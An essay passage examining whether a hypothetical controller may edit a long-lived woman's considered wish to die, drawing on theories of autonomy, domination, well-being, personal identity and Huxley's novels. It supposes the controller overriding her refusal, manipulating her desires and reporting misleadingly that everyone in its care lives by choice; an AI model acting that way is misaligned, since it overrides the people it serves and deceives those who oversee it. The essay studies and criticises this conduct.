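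A doctor who first met Ana after the edit could innocently take her word that she was happy with it. The controller, like a liar who hears his own lie repeated, can't do this because it knows that the edit is why she says so.

Ana might still make her new wish her own. Enoch thinks that people can do this with a preference that an injustice gave them, perhaps by understanding how they came to have it and then endorsing it. But he thinks it plausible that their motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect. So it matters how much the controller changed. If it removed only the wish to die, Ana could judge the result by her other values and might be glad to keep it. If it also edited her opinion of edits, her endorsement would itself be a product of the wrong. Even if she did make the wish her own, that would not excuse the controller, just as Dax Cowart did not excuse his doctors although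 he was glad to be alive.

On Enoch's account, if the edited Ana's wish to live is not autonomous, one of the main reasons for respecting it is missing, and somebody might propose a second edit to restore her wish to die. But Enoch does not accept that a lack of autonomy is a reason to interfere. He also distinguishes between living by your own deep commitments and having the final say about your life, and Ana could still claim the final say even if the controller had given her the commitments. There is also a practical reason to leave her alone, which is that she can still change her mind later, whereas a mistaken second edit may lead to her death.

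## Is a person made content to go on living like a happy slave?

Of the three people, Carla would come closest to the *happy slave*, who endorses their own subjection. If a controller edited her so that she no longer minded her carers deciding when she eats and goes out, she would be content with a life that other people run, which is what troubles philosophers about the happy slave. Ana ran her own life before the edit and might still run most of it afterwards. She resembles the slave mainly because someone else's power, rather than her own judgement, explains her contentment. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes her contentment any less her own.

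### The contented servant

The happy slave is a problem for anyone who thinks that people govern their own lives as long as they do what they want. A slave who longs to escape is plainly unfree, but a slave who doesn't want to escape has no such frustrated desire. The problem also arises outside modern philosophy. According to *The Happy Slave Isn't Free*, some interpreters of the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, beginning with Guo Xiang (died 312), equate freedom with contentment. The article rejects their reading, partly because of the happy slave.

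Philosophers now often discuss a less extreme example, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary (*Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*), she buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job, and he does not defer to her on other matters in return. She forms few interests of her own and ranks them below his. In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, Hill (2012) asks what right we could have to complain if she sacrifices only her own interests. He answers that servile people fail to understand or value their own moral rights.

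By this standard the edited Ana need not be servile, since she might want to live and still insist on all her rights. But if the edit also persuaded her that the controller had been entitled to edit her, she would no longer recognize one of those rights, and Hill could call her servile on that point.

Harry Frankfurt's theory makes it harder to deny that the wife is autonomous. He holds that a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to do this. Gerald Dworkin likewise accepted that someone who wanted to live at others' command could be an autonomous slave. There are good reasons to judge autonomy without judging what people want. Otherwise we might insult people who have thought hard about a life of obedience, such as nuns, or dismiss Ana's considered wish to die simply because most people do not share it.

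Some philosophers hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls "strong substantive" theories, on which nobody can autonomously prefer to be enslaved or subservient. Such theories would count against the slave's contentment and perhaps the edited Carla's. But wanting to live isn't subservient, so if something is wrong with the edited Ana's desire, it must be how she came by it or the power others have over her.

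### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case in which two people have the same values but seem to hold them differently. Cyr's *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* gives Matt King's adaptation. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly. Beth is just as talented but finds other pursuits more fulfilling, so she works only as much as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth and asks psychologists to find out what makes Ann so industrious. Neuroscientists then implant Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase the values that compete with it. Beth becomes as devoted to her work as Ann, and when she reflects on her way of life, she fully supports it.

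Most people would say that only Ann's devotion is her own. Since the two now have the same values and endorse them equally, the difference must lie in how they acquired them. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) thinks cases like this show that a theory of autonomy has to take a person's past into account.

Mele's own explanation is mainly that a person does not hold a value autonomously if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their control over their own mental life and, as a result, are practically unable to give it up. Editing Ana certainly bypasses her control. Whether she can give up her new desire to live depends on how the controller made it. If she could think about her life for a year and again conclude that it was complete, the second condition would not be met.

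That ability might be worth little in practice. Weimer points out that a manipulator could make the new values so central that the victim judges everything else by them. Ana might question her work, her friendships and her taste in music without ever questioning whether to go on living.

The philosopher John Christman has proposed two tests of whether a value is autonomous. A value passes the first if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and the approval did not come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. Ana refused the edit, so her new desire fails. Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the value after reflecting at length on it and its history. Weimer objects that the answer depends on the person's present mind, which the manipulator has changed. A manipulator could therefore make Ana pass by removing her dislike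 of interference along with her wish to die.

Even a desire that someone chose to acquire can stop being autonomous. Weimer describes another of Mele's examples, in which an addiction specialist called Alice deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the desire. Ana could end up like Alice, without anyone having wronged her, if she had requested the edit at 30 and could not shed the resulting desire after judging her life complete.

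### Does it matter how she came to want it?

Frankfurt denied that a person's past matters in this way. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits well with the rest of their mind, he wrote, then as far as moral responsibility goes, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*).

This is less strange than it sounds, because Beth can explain and defend her new values as well as Ann can. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that first gave them values, and the philosopher Michael McKenna calls the values children start with "dumb luck". The desire to live that Ana had at five came from evolution, also without her consent. Cyr also discusses philosophers who use Beth's case to argue that if earlier causes determine everything we do, we are no more responsible for our actions than she is. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd might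 decide that Beth is responsible.

Mele replies that only a certain kind of past matters. In his clearest cases, someone has built up a system of values over years and is responsible for having it, and then a manipulator suddenly and radically replaces it without their consent. Small children have no such system to replace, but Ana had one when the controller edited her.

Mele's condition does not fit Ana's case perfectly. He has in mind transformations as drastic as giving an exceptionally kind person the values of a ruthless killer, but the edit may change only one of Ana's desires. His condition also concerns very recent manipulation, whereas a hundred years later the edited Ana would have made many decisions because of her desire to live, and some people would say that she had made it her own by then.

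Both sides can agree that the dean wronged Beth, since Frankfurt could say that her new values are fully hers and that the dean was still wrong to instill them. The disagreement affects how we should view her later choices. When the controller reports that everyone in its care is alive by choice, the report is true of Ana on Frankfurt's theory. If Mele is right and she cannot shed the desire, the report is misleading at best, because the controller made the choice for her.

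### Power over one's own life

In Marina Oshana's theory, autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as their mind. She thinks autonomous people have actual power and authority over the choices that set the direction of their lives. A slave lacks this power, however content they are. The edited Carla would lack it too, because her carers would still run her day.

Ana's case is less clear. If the controller took away her option to die, she might still choose her work, her friends and where she lived, whereas a slave controls almost nothing. But when a life could last indefinitely, deciding when it ends is one of the most important choices in it. Oshana could reasonably hold that Ana is not autonomous without that choice.

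Christman argues that theories like Oshana's commit us to political perfectionism, the view that governments should promote particular ideas of a good life. Stoljar denies this in *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*, and also denies that perfectionism is indefensible. Others think that such theories encourage paternalism, a charge that Humphries (2025) tries to answer in *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

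A controller could exploit the paternalism problem by closing Ana's exit, pointing out that she now lacks power over her own life, and claiming a right to edit her on the grounds that the wishes of people who are not autonomous count for less. But on Oshana's theory, Ana would lack autonomy because the controller had taken that power from her, and her judgement might be as good as ever. Her lack of autonomy would therefore be a reason to give the power back.

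Examples such as the happy slave cannot settle which theory is right, because people react to them differently. Khader (2020) describes the same disagreement over more ordinary cases. Some theorists see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others see the same person as a central example of diminished autonomy.

Republican political philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) make a different objection. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, argues that people are unfree when they are subject to someone else's unchecked power, which he calls *domination*, even if that power is never used. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and nobody could stop him. On this view, a controller that could rewrite anyone's desires at will would dominate everyone in its care, including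 people whose desires it had never changed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, someone who claims authority over part of her own life is claiming that nobody else may exercise power over it unless she authorises it. If Ana has authority over her own desires, the controller needs her permission, and she should not have to rely on its good character. She would need some way to refuse an edit, and other people would need the power to stop the controller if it ignored her.

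One could object that having the ability to edit Ana does not wrong her if the controller never asked for it and never uses it. Republicans can accept that the controller is blameless and still say that Ana is in a bad position that somebody ought to change.

Unlike Mele's concern, domination requires someone to do the dominating. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* describes a case by Xiaofei Liu in which a man called Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals that give him his character and values. The signals come from a machine that nobody designed or controls. If signals like these removed Ana's wish to die, they would bypass her reasoning as completely as an edit would, so there would be the same reason to doubt that the new desire was hers. But nobody would have dominated or wronged her.

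### The wish and the exit

A controller can keep Ana's wish to die or edit it away, and it can leave her exit open or close it. The table shows what four kinds of theory likely imply about each of the four resulting cases. "Endorsement" covers Frankfurt and Dworkin, "history" covers Mele's view and Christman's original one, "position" is Oshana's theory, and "domination" is Pettit's.

| | Exit open | Exit closed |
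|---|---|---|
| Wish left alone | Endorsement, history and position: nothing is wrong. Domination: Ana is unfree if the controller could edit her or close her exit whenever it liked. | Endorsement and history: her wish is her own, but she cannot carry it out. Position: she lacks power over a central choice. Domination: the controller has used its power against her. |
| Wish edited away | Endorsement: nothing is wrong with her new desire if she is wholehearted about it. History: the desire is not her own. Position: nothing is wrong unless the controller can keep changing what she wants. Domination: the controller has used its power against her. | Endorsement: nothing is wrong with her desire, and the closed exit does not frustrate it. History: the desire is not her own. Position: she lacks power over a central choice, however content she is. Domination: the controller has used its power against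 her twice. |

The endorsement theory has an awkward result in the right-hand column. If the controller closes Ana's exit and leaves her mind alone, she endorses a wish she cannot act on. If it then edits her desires, the frustration disappears. A controller that cared only about whether people could live by desires they endorsed would therefore have a reason to edit her as well as close her exit.

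Frankfurt's defenders could answer that his theory is about whether a person's desires are her own, and that losing an option is a separate loss of freedom. John Locke made a similar distinction in the seventeenth century. He imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays. Locke said the man stays willingly but is not free to leave. The edited Ana, if her exit is closed, is like this man, except that the controller also made her want to stay.

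It is not obvious which intervention would be worse on its own. If the controller only closed her exit, Ana would know what she had lost and could argue, protest and look for help, but she might spend centuries in a life she considered finished. If it only edited her, she could leave at any time but would never want to. Someone who cared most about keeping their own mind would prefer the closed exit, while someone who dreaded an endless life might prefer the edit. On Oshana's theory only the closed exit is clearly a problem, and on Mele's only the edit is.

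### Brave New World

Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* imagines a society of happy slaves. The World State clones its citizens and conditions them to like the work it has designed them for. Its controller, Mustapha Mond, boasts that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". A drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. The citizens' contentment makes them easier to control. Schermer's *Brave New World versus Island* describes a scene in which low-caste workers start to jostle while waiting for their soma ration, and an official quietens them by threatening to stop handing it out.

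Schermer thinks it is too simple to say that these people are not being themselves. Bernard, one of the characters, would rather be "myself and nasty" than take soma, so taking it would be inauthentic for him. Lenina shares her society's values completely, so she is being herself when she takes it. For Schermer, the problem is that the World State has created people who almost entirely lack the ability to question how they live.

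Before the edit, Ana is more like Bernard than Lenina, because she has a settled view that the people around her may not share and she objects to losing it. Afterwards she is still unlike Lenina, because the controller may have left her critical abilities intact. In that respect, the comparison with the novel makes her edit look worse than it is.

In another respect, the World State looks better than a controller that edits desires. Schermer observes that the World State allows only one view of the good life and banishes people with other views to remote islands. Banishment is harsh, but it leaves them with their opinions. A controller that edited everyone who thought their life was complete would remove that opinion, so no dissidents would be left.

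Schermer compares the novel with *Island*, Huxley's 1962 utopia, whose people take a drug called moksha-medicine a few times a year to understand themselves better. At their first ceremony, a doctor asks adolescents what they will do with the experience once it has passed. A controller could offer Ana something similar. If she accepted and then changed her mind about dying, she would have taken part in the change. But Schermer notes that *Island* also describes a society with a single view of the good life, so a gentler drug would not by itself protect people who disagreed. In *Preference adaptation and human enhancement*, Schermer (2013) grants that people engineered to want only what they have may be happier, but argues that they lose self-determination.

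The World State's citizens never had other values to overwrite, and neither would an artificial mind built to enjoy serving people. Steve Petersen has argued that building such minds could be permissible because they would be doing what they wanted. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply that any artificial mind with human-like moral status should have self-respect and the freedom to reconsider its values. Adam Bales argues that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* lists abilities that an autonomous individual may need, including forming coherent value judgements and responding appropriately to reasons. A willing servant might have them all. Mele takes no position on whether beings who come into existence with a full set of values are responsible for what they do. Ana's complaint is easier to state than the servant's because she already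 had values and refused to give them up.

### Does benevolence change the verdict?

Slave owners use slaves for their own benefit, whereas a controller might edit Ana for hers. This difference does not affect any of the verdicts in the table. Suppose the dean had wanted Beth to have a more satisfying career and had not cared about the university's output. The neuroscientists would have bypassed her judgement just as completely, and she would have been just as much in the dean's power. A benevolent motive makes us think better of the dean, but it does not make Beth's new values any more her own.

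Claims of benevolence also deserve suspicion, since slave owners often said that slavery was good for the people they enslaved. When a controller benefits from Ana's satisfaction score or the fees for her care, we could ask whether it would still want to edit her if it gained nothing by keeping her alive.

A stronger objection to the comparison is that life, unlike slavery, is usually good. We distrust the happy slave's contentment partly because we know slavery is bad for them. If Ana's life is worth living, her new contentment is accurate, even though she did not reach it by her own judgement. Likewise, the device that made someone believe the Earth is flat could make them believe, correctly, that it is round. But they would not have worked this out themselves, and the next belief the device gave them might be false.

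But Ana need not have been mistaken about any of this. She could have agreed that her days were pleasant and still thought she had had enough of them, just as a person can leave a party they are enjoying.

Citizens of the World State stay in perfect health until they die in their sixties, and their conditioning has removed any fear of death. If treating them this way is wrong only because they lose good years, the objection does not apply to Ana, who gains years. If it is also wrong because the state made a decision that was theirs to make, then the controller wrongs Ana in the same way by making the opposite decision for her.

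Benevolence could still matter if the benefit to Ana were large enough to outweigh the loss of autonomy, though whether she would be better off at all is a separate question. A controller that relied on this benefit would still have to explain why changing what Ana cares about requires less permission than removing her appendix.

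## Would the edited person be better off, and would it be the same person?

On most theories of well-being, the edited Ana would be better off than if she had died, provided she enjoys her remaining life. The main exceptions are theories on which giving people a new desire and then satisfying it does them no good. All of this assumes that the woman enjoying the extra centuries is still Ana. Removing a single wish would almost certainly leave her the same person, but a much larger edit might not.

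Most philosophers still sort theories of well-being into the three kinds Parfit (1984) distinguished in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

### Pleasure

Hedonists can judge Ana's case without paying much attention to the edit. She was not in pain or despair beforehand. If her days held even slightly more pleasure than displeasure, she was better off alive and was mistaken about her interests when she wished to die. The edit benefits her by keeping her alive and by adding whatever enjoyment comes with wanting to live. Taking away her option to die would give her much of the same benefit, unless feeling trapped spoiled her days.

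Parfit thought that pleasures have nothing in common except that people want them while they are having them. This led him to a version of hedonism on which one experience is better than another if the person, knowing what both are like, prefers it. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, so on this view the torment was better for him. Ana could likewise say that her pleasant days are no longer worth much to her because she would rather not be having them. But this hedonism counts only preferences about what people can notice in their own experience. If the controller edited Ana secretly and she never found out, her earlier wish not to be edited would not count.

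Argonov (2008), in *Artificial Programming of Human Needs*, uses a similar picture to predict what people would do if they could choose their own desires. He assumes that a rational person tries to maximise

U = q × T

where q is the person's average comfort and T is the length of time they can look ahead, which can't exceed the rest of their life. People now spend much of their effort raising q. If they could rewire themselves to enjoy anything, q would always be high, and the only way left to increase U would be to live longer. Argonov therefore rejects the usual fear that such people would end up like laboratory rats that stimulate their own brains and lose interest in food. He expects them to work on medicine, safety and replacement body parts. He even doubts that they would choose constant bliss, because someone who felt equally good in every situation would get no warning of danger.

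If Argonov is right, Ana might ask for an edit herself once it was available. But his formula can't account for her considered wish to die. Under the formula, a longer life is always better when q is positive, so only people who expect more discomfort than comfort have a reason to want to die, and anyone who could reprogram themselves could remove that reason. Ana is comfortable and still wants to die, so either she is irrational or she cares about something besides comfort and time. The formula doesn't show which. Argonov accepts that such calculations won't guide everyone. His prediction is also about people who program themselves, and he warns that a state able to program its citizens by force could pursue almost any goal.

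### Satisfied desires

Desire theories have more trouble with Ana, because the edit changes what she wants as well as what she gets. Parfit introduced the problem with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*, where he would be glad of whichever he chose. If we went only by the preferences he ends up with, whichever he chose would count as better. Parfit concluded that we should judge each alternative by the desires he would have in it. If he would be very glad to have read the play and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, staying at home is better for him.

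In Ana's case, this method compares two lives that both contain a good deal of satisfaction. If the controller releases her, she gets what she has wanted for decades. If it edits her, it frustrates that wish, but she then gets the life she has come to want. The comparison depends on how strong her desires are and how many of them she satisfies, so a controller that can set the strength of her new desire can decide the result.

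An example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, discussed at length in St. Jules's *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, makes this look even stranger. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam and devoted to his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would wipe out these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are all easy to get, so he would satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime if he took the pill. If getting what you want is all that matters, the pill would be good for him.

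In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood describes a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career. None of these appeals to you, but the offer includes a pill that will gradually make you want them. Your present life is decent but has some disappointments, and the new one would satisfy far more of your desires. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you. He also says that he would not take the offer and that refusing it does not seem irrational, because he doubts that rational people must always aim at what is best for themselves.

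Ana could use this against the controller. She could admit that the edited life would be better for her and still refuse it without making a mistake. So showing that an edit would benefit her does not show that her refusal is irrational, let alone that anyone may overrule it.

One might instead judge the edit by the desires Ana has now. Heathwood thinks this gives bad results in ordinary cases. It implies that someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but who would love it, is better off sticking to the dull food they know. The verdict may also depend on whether the edit happens. If "actual desires" means the desires Ana ends up with, the edit would have been bad for her if the controller refrains and good for her if it goes ahead. The controller could then claim that the edit is good for her and make that true by carrying it out.

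### Adding up desires or judging a life

In Parfit's best-known example in this area, someone injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is not unpleasant in itself and becomes painful only if it goes unsatisfied for an hour, but you have ample supplies of the drug. The injection and its after-effects feel neither good nor bad. You would rather not be addicted, but this preference is weaker than the morning cravings.

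What Parfit calls a *summative* theory adds the strength of every satisfied desire and subtracts the strength of every frustrated one. If satisfying each morning's craving counts for 5, and your frustrated wish not to be an addict counts for 3 a day, the drug leaves you 2 points better off every day. Parfit found it implausible that this would benefit you at all. He preferred *global* theories, which count only preferences about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. You prefer not to be an addict, both before and after the injection, so on a global theory the drug is bad for you.

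Like the addict, the edited Ana wakes every morning with a desire that is almost certain to be satisfied, since she wants to be alive and already is. On a summative theory, the controller benefits her each day by having created that desire.

But the global theory does not protect Ana as it protects the addict. The drug adds a craving and leaves the addict's view of their life alone, so that view can count against the craving. The edit changes Ana's view of her life. The original Ana wants her life to end now that it is complete, and the edited Ana wants it to continue. These conflicting preferences are both about her whole life. A controller could therefore satisfy a global theory by editing Ana's opinion of her whole life instead of giving her small daily pleasures.

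Heathwood doubts that even Parfit's original example works. If you strongly want an injection, know that you are getting it and still want it while it happens, it seems bound to be pleasant, and Parfit's own account of pleasure implies that it is. The drug then looks much like a daily cup of coffee that you never have to go without. Heathwood compares your wish not to be addicted with the guilt of someone whose strict religious upbringing makes them disapprove of innocent pleasures. He says the best thing for that person would be to get rid of the disapproval.

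A controller could say the same about Ana's objection to living longer. But the comparison works only if her objection is as groundless as the religious guilt. Ana has thought about hers for decades and isn't refusing something harmless out of habit.

Very long lives create another problem for summative theories. Parfit imagined choosing between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up the good in each day, the endless life eventually has the higher total, but Parfit did not believe that it would be better for him.

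Heathwood defends the drab life step by step, first comparing the fifty superb years with a hundred years that are each about 95% as good. The longer life seems better. The same step is then repeated, each time doubling the length with another small loss of quality. If each life is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first, however drab it is. At the lengths relevant to Ana, the quality has hardly dropped. After three doublings the life lasts 400 years, and each year is still about 86% as good as one of the original fifty.

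The argument relies on our preferring each longer life to the one before, and Heathwood asks us to imagine living these lives while wanting exactly what they contain. Ana does not want exactly what they contain, and she would reject one of the early steps even though the extra years would be almost as good as those she has already had. She would reject it because she has had enough, which has little to do with a gradual loss of quality. If our desires determine what is good for us, it is not obvious that she is wrong.

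### Making desires in order to satisfy them

St. Jules argues that theories like these should not give credit for new desires. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality is "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". St. Jules applies this to preferences, arguing that it is good to satisfy a preference someone has, but not good in itself to create a preference and satisfy it.

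On this view, Arneson's pill would be bad for him if he prefers not to take it. It would frustrate what he cares about now, and satisfying his new desires could not make up for that. An edit would be bad for Ana for the same reason. Her wish to die exists whether or not the controller acts, but her wish to go on living would exist only if the controller created it. Once she has that new wish, it matters like any other.

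St. Jules considers the objection that people are often wrong about what is good for them. A child may refuse medicine, and a young person may care too little about old age. But they are neglecting feelings and wishes they already have or will have anyway. Ana isn't, because if the controller leaves her alone, she will never have the desires that would make her glad of the edit.

Another reply is that Ana's old and new desires are too different to compare, so the edit is neither better nor worse for her. St. Jules points out that we would then have no reason, for the person's own sake, to prevent such a change. Arneson likewise concluded that we should be "neither glad nor sad" about a friend who swallowed the pill by accident. That seems too indifferent, at least if we could still stop the friend from swallowing it and they were begging us to help.

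The strongest doubt about St. Jules's view is that people often seem to benefit from new desires. Someone who falls in love with music at forty gains both a desire and the means of satisfying it, and their life seems richer for it. Parents who awaken a small child's curiosity also seem to do the child some good. St. Jules could say that most people already want to have interests and enjoy themselves, so a new passion satisfies an older, more general wish. This reply works fairly well for adults but less well for infants, who have few general wishes. St. Jules also considers a compromise in which new desires count only when the gain is large enough. A controller could then still justify editing Ana by pointing to enough extra centuries of life, and St. Jules rejects the compromise because it imposes too much on other people.

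### A list of goods

Parfit's examples of things that might be good for us regardless of our desires include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being aware of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty.

The edited Ana could have centuries of the good things on the list, but she would also have been manipulated, and we can't tell from the list alone how much that matters. A list theorist would have to decide whether the manipulation is a single bad event or continues for as long as Ana lives by the desire the controller gave her. If it is a single event, the controller could always outweigh it by keeping her alive longer. If it continues, it grows along with the good things. People who disagree about the edit would probably disagree about this too.

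On a list theory, more knowledge or friendship would still be good for Ana even if she had no interest in them, so the controller would have some reason to keep her alive even without editing her. The edit becomes more attractive on the *hybrid* theories that Parfit discussed at the end of his essay, on which a life goes well when the person has good things and also wants them. Before the edit, Ana might have had good friendships but little interest in them. Afterwards she would have the friendships and care about them, which is perhaps the best argument a benevolent controller could give for the edit.

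### Better at one time and worse at another

In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same preference can be good for a person judged from one time and bad judged from another. Some experiences change us so much that the things we come to prefer are better for the people we have become, though our earlier selves might still have been better off changing in some other way or not at all. So the edited Ana can be right that living is now good for her, even if the original Ana is also right that the edit was bad for her.

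In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that we risk contradicting ourselves if we hold both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us. He starts from someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single, and he thinks the difficulty is more than a disagreement between two times. Ana's case suggests how the contradiction could arise. She prefers release to the edit, so by her preference release is better for her. But the edited life contains more satisfied desire than release does, so the edit is better by that measure, even though both standards appeal to what she wants.

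Richard Pettigrew suggests that a person facing such a choice shouldn't let their values at any single time settle it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he treats a person as a group of selves with different values. He argues that we have to decide whether to go by our current values, our past ones, our future ones or some combination. In LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves*, he compares the present self to the head of a university department. The job rotates, and whoever holds it may give some extra weight to their own projects but must also consider everyone else's.

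Ana's past and future selves might well outvote her present self. For most of her life she wanted to live, and the selves who would exist after the edit would want to live too. But the Ana of two hundred years ago wanted to live because of things she cared about then, and she might not have wanted to force a later self to continue without them. The post-edit selves should not have a vote on whether to create them, because the edit itself would make them want to live.

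The comparison also counts against the controller in a simpler way. Pettigrew's theory describes how one member of the group should decide on behalf of the others, whereas the controller is more like an outsider who takes over the department and replaces the staff. Pettigrew does discuss outsiders in connection with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, and there he too distrusts approval that the nudge itself may have produced.

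### What could make Ana want to go on?

Bernard Williams thought that a life as long as Ana's would eventually leave a person with nothing to live for. He named his essay after Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tested an elixir of life on her. At 342 she is bored, indifferent and cold, and she chooses to die rather than take it again. According to *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020), Williams argues that death is normally bad for the person who dies and that immortality would be intolerable.

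Both claims depend on what he calls *categorical desires*. Many of our desires assume that we will be alive. Someone who expects to be alive next week wants to have enough food then, but this need not give them a reason to stay alive. A categorical desire does. For example, a novelist who badly wants to finish her book has a reason to live until she finishes it. Death is bad for people because it defeats desires of this kind. If a very long life uses them all up, death stops being bad for that reason. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's point that the argument applies to very long lives as much as to endless ones, since Elina has lived for only 342 years.

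*Williams on immortality*, a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, distinguishes two kinds of desire. We can satisfy some desires, like an itch, either by getting what we want or by making the desire go away. We can satisfy a categorical desire only by getting what we want. The controller treats Ana's wish to die like an itch. If she wanted only to stop feeling bored, removing the boredom would give her what she wanted. But if she wants her life to end because she thinks it is complete, removing the wish gives her nothing she asked for.

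Williams set two conditions that an endless life would have to meet to be worth hoping for. It must clearly be me who lives it, and the life must be suitably related to the aims I now have in wanting to survive at all. If the edit gave Ana a passion for astronomy and she woke up eager for another thousand years, she would have a categorical desire again, and death would again be bad for her. But her new life still seems to fail the second condition, because before the edit she had no aims in wanting to survive that it could be related to. One could also say that the condition doesn't apply, since Williams wrote it for people who hope to live on, but either way the edit does not fulfil any hope of hers.

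The controller might do better to revive an old passion than to invent one. Suppose Ana's passion in her first century was astronomy. Reviving it would at least connect her new life with aims she once had. But she may have lost interest because she had learned everything she wanted to know. To make astronomy exciting again, the controller might have to remove her knowledge of it, and perhaps her memories of the years she spent learning it. The more old pleasures the controller restored this way, the less of the present Ana would remain.

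This is close to the dilemma that *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) attributes to Williams, in which an immortal life either becomes torturously boring or is one that our present selves could never experience. The same article argues that boredom may not be inevitable, because people can enjoy things they have done many times before. John Martin Fischer made a similar reply to Williams. If these replies are right, some people could live for centuries without needing an edit.

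Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's claim, on which people with certain unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Editing would remove that uncertainty for Ana, because a controller could give her those features. She would still have to decide whether she wanted to become someone who enjoyed the next thousand years, and she has already said that she does not.

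### Small edits and large ones

If the edit changes only one desire, Ana survives it. The people who know her would notice little except that she had stopped talking about dying. She gets the benefits of her longer life, but she is also the person whose refusal the controller ignored.

If the edit changes nearly everything, the controller may have ended Ana's life and put a successor in her body. Philosophers who think a person is a living human organism would deny this, since the organism is still there. For those who think psychological continuity makes someone the same person, the answer would depend on how much has changed.

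Parfit took this approach in *Reasons and Persons*. He held that memories, intentions, beliefs and desires connect us to our earlier selves. He called these connections strong if a person has at least half as many from one day to the next as nearly everyone does. On the psychological view he set out, someone is the same person as an earlier one if an overlapping chain of strong connections links them and nobody else is linked to the earlier person in this way.

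A controller could satisfy this definition by working slowly. Suppose that it replaced a random 1% of Ana's memories, beliefs and desires every day. Each day would preserve 99% of them, far more than half, so the chain would never break. The share of the original that remained after n days would be

0.99ⁿ

This falls to about half after 69 days and about 2.6% after a year. By the definition, the woman at the end of the year would still be Ana, but if the controller made the same change in one night, Ana would no longer exist. Heathwood likewise makes his pill work gradually, so that you survive the change even if a psychological theory of identity is true.

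It would be strange if the speed of the procedure determined whether Ana had reason to look forward to the edited woman's happiness. Parfit concluded that we should care about psychological connections rather than identity. These connections come in degrees, and very few would be left after a year of slow editing. The original Ana would therefore have about as little reason to look forward to that happiness after slow editing as after fast editing.

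This weakens the argument that an edit is good for Ana. The more the controller changes her, the smaller her stake in the life that follows, until its pleasures hardly benefit her. If a successor lived happily for centuries, that might still be a good thing, but the controller could not defend the edit as a kindness to Ana, because the benefit would go to someone else.

If a complete rewrite ends Ana, she has died, which is what she wanted. She might prefer that to a small edit that kept her alive against her will. But she never agreed to give her body, her name and her friendships to someone else, and her friends would have lost her without knowing it. The controller's report that everyone in its care was alive by choice would also be false, because Ana would be dead.

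Parfit's view also has an uncomfortable implication for Ana. After several centuries she may have only faint connections to the woman she was at 30, even if nobody has ever interfered with her. If weak connections reduce one self's authority over another, her wishes at 30 can't easily bind her now. But the same reasoning might limit what she can decide for a self three hundred years from now. This gives the controller little support, because that later self will exist only if Ana goes on living.

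A small edit might also lead to larger changes. Ana's wish to die fits with her other beliefs and habits. She thinks her life is complete, and she may have given up long projects and said some of her goodbyes. With only the wish removed, she would still believe her life was complete but want another century of it. She might be comfortable with that, as many people are with mixed feelings. Or she might revise her other beliefs to fit the new desire, and nobody can predict how far she would revise them.

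### Feeling like oneself after brain stimulation

Nobody has edited a wish to die in this way, but many people have had deep brain stimulation, mostly for Parkinson's disease, and researchers have asked some of them whether they still feel like themselves. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, interviewed 29 patients before and after surgery. Their movement improved, but 19 described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves afterwards. De Haan and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 people who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt they had become more themselves, as though the illness had been hiding who they were.

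These reports do not show that the electrodes changed anyone's identity, because other things change after surgery too. People with Parkinson's disease usually take less medication, which can leave them apathetic, and some have to get used to a life that no longer revolves around being ill. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* and found that philosophers had written a great deal about the threat to patients' identities on the basis of very few first-hand studies. They still thought that the changes patients describe deserve serious attention.

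Patients who feel unlike themselves are still the same people in the ordinary sense, since they remember the operation and regret some of its effects. Their complaint is about authenticity. Someone can likewise remain the same person after an edit and still find the result alien.

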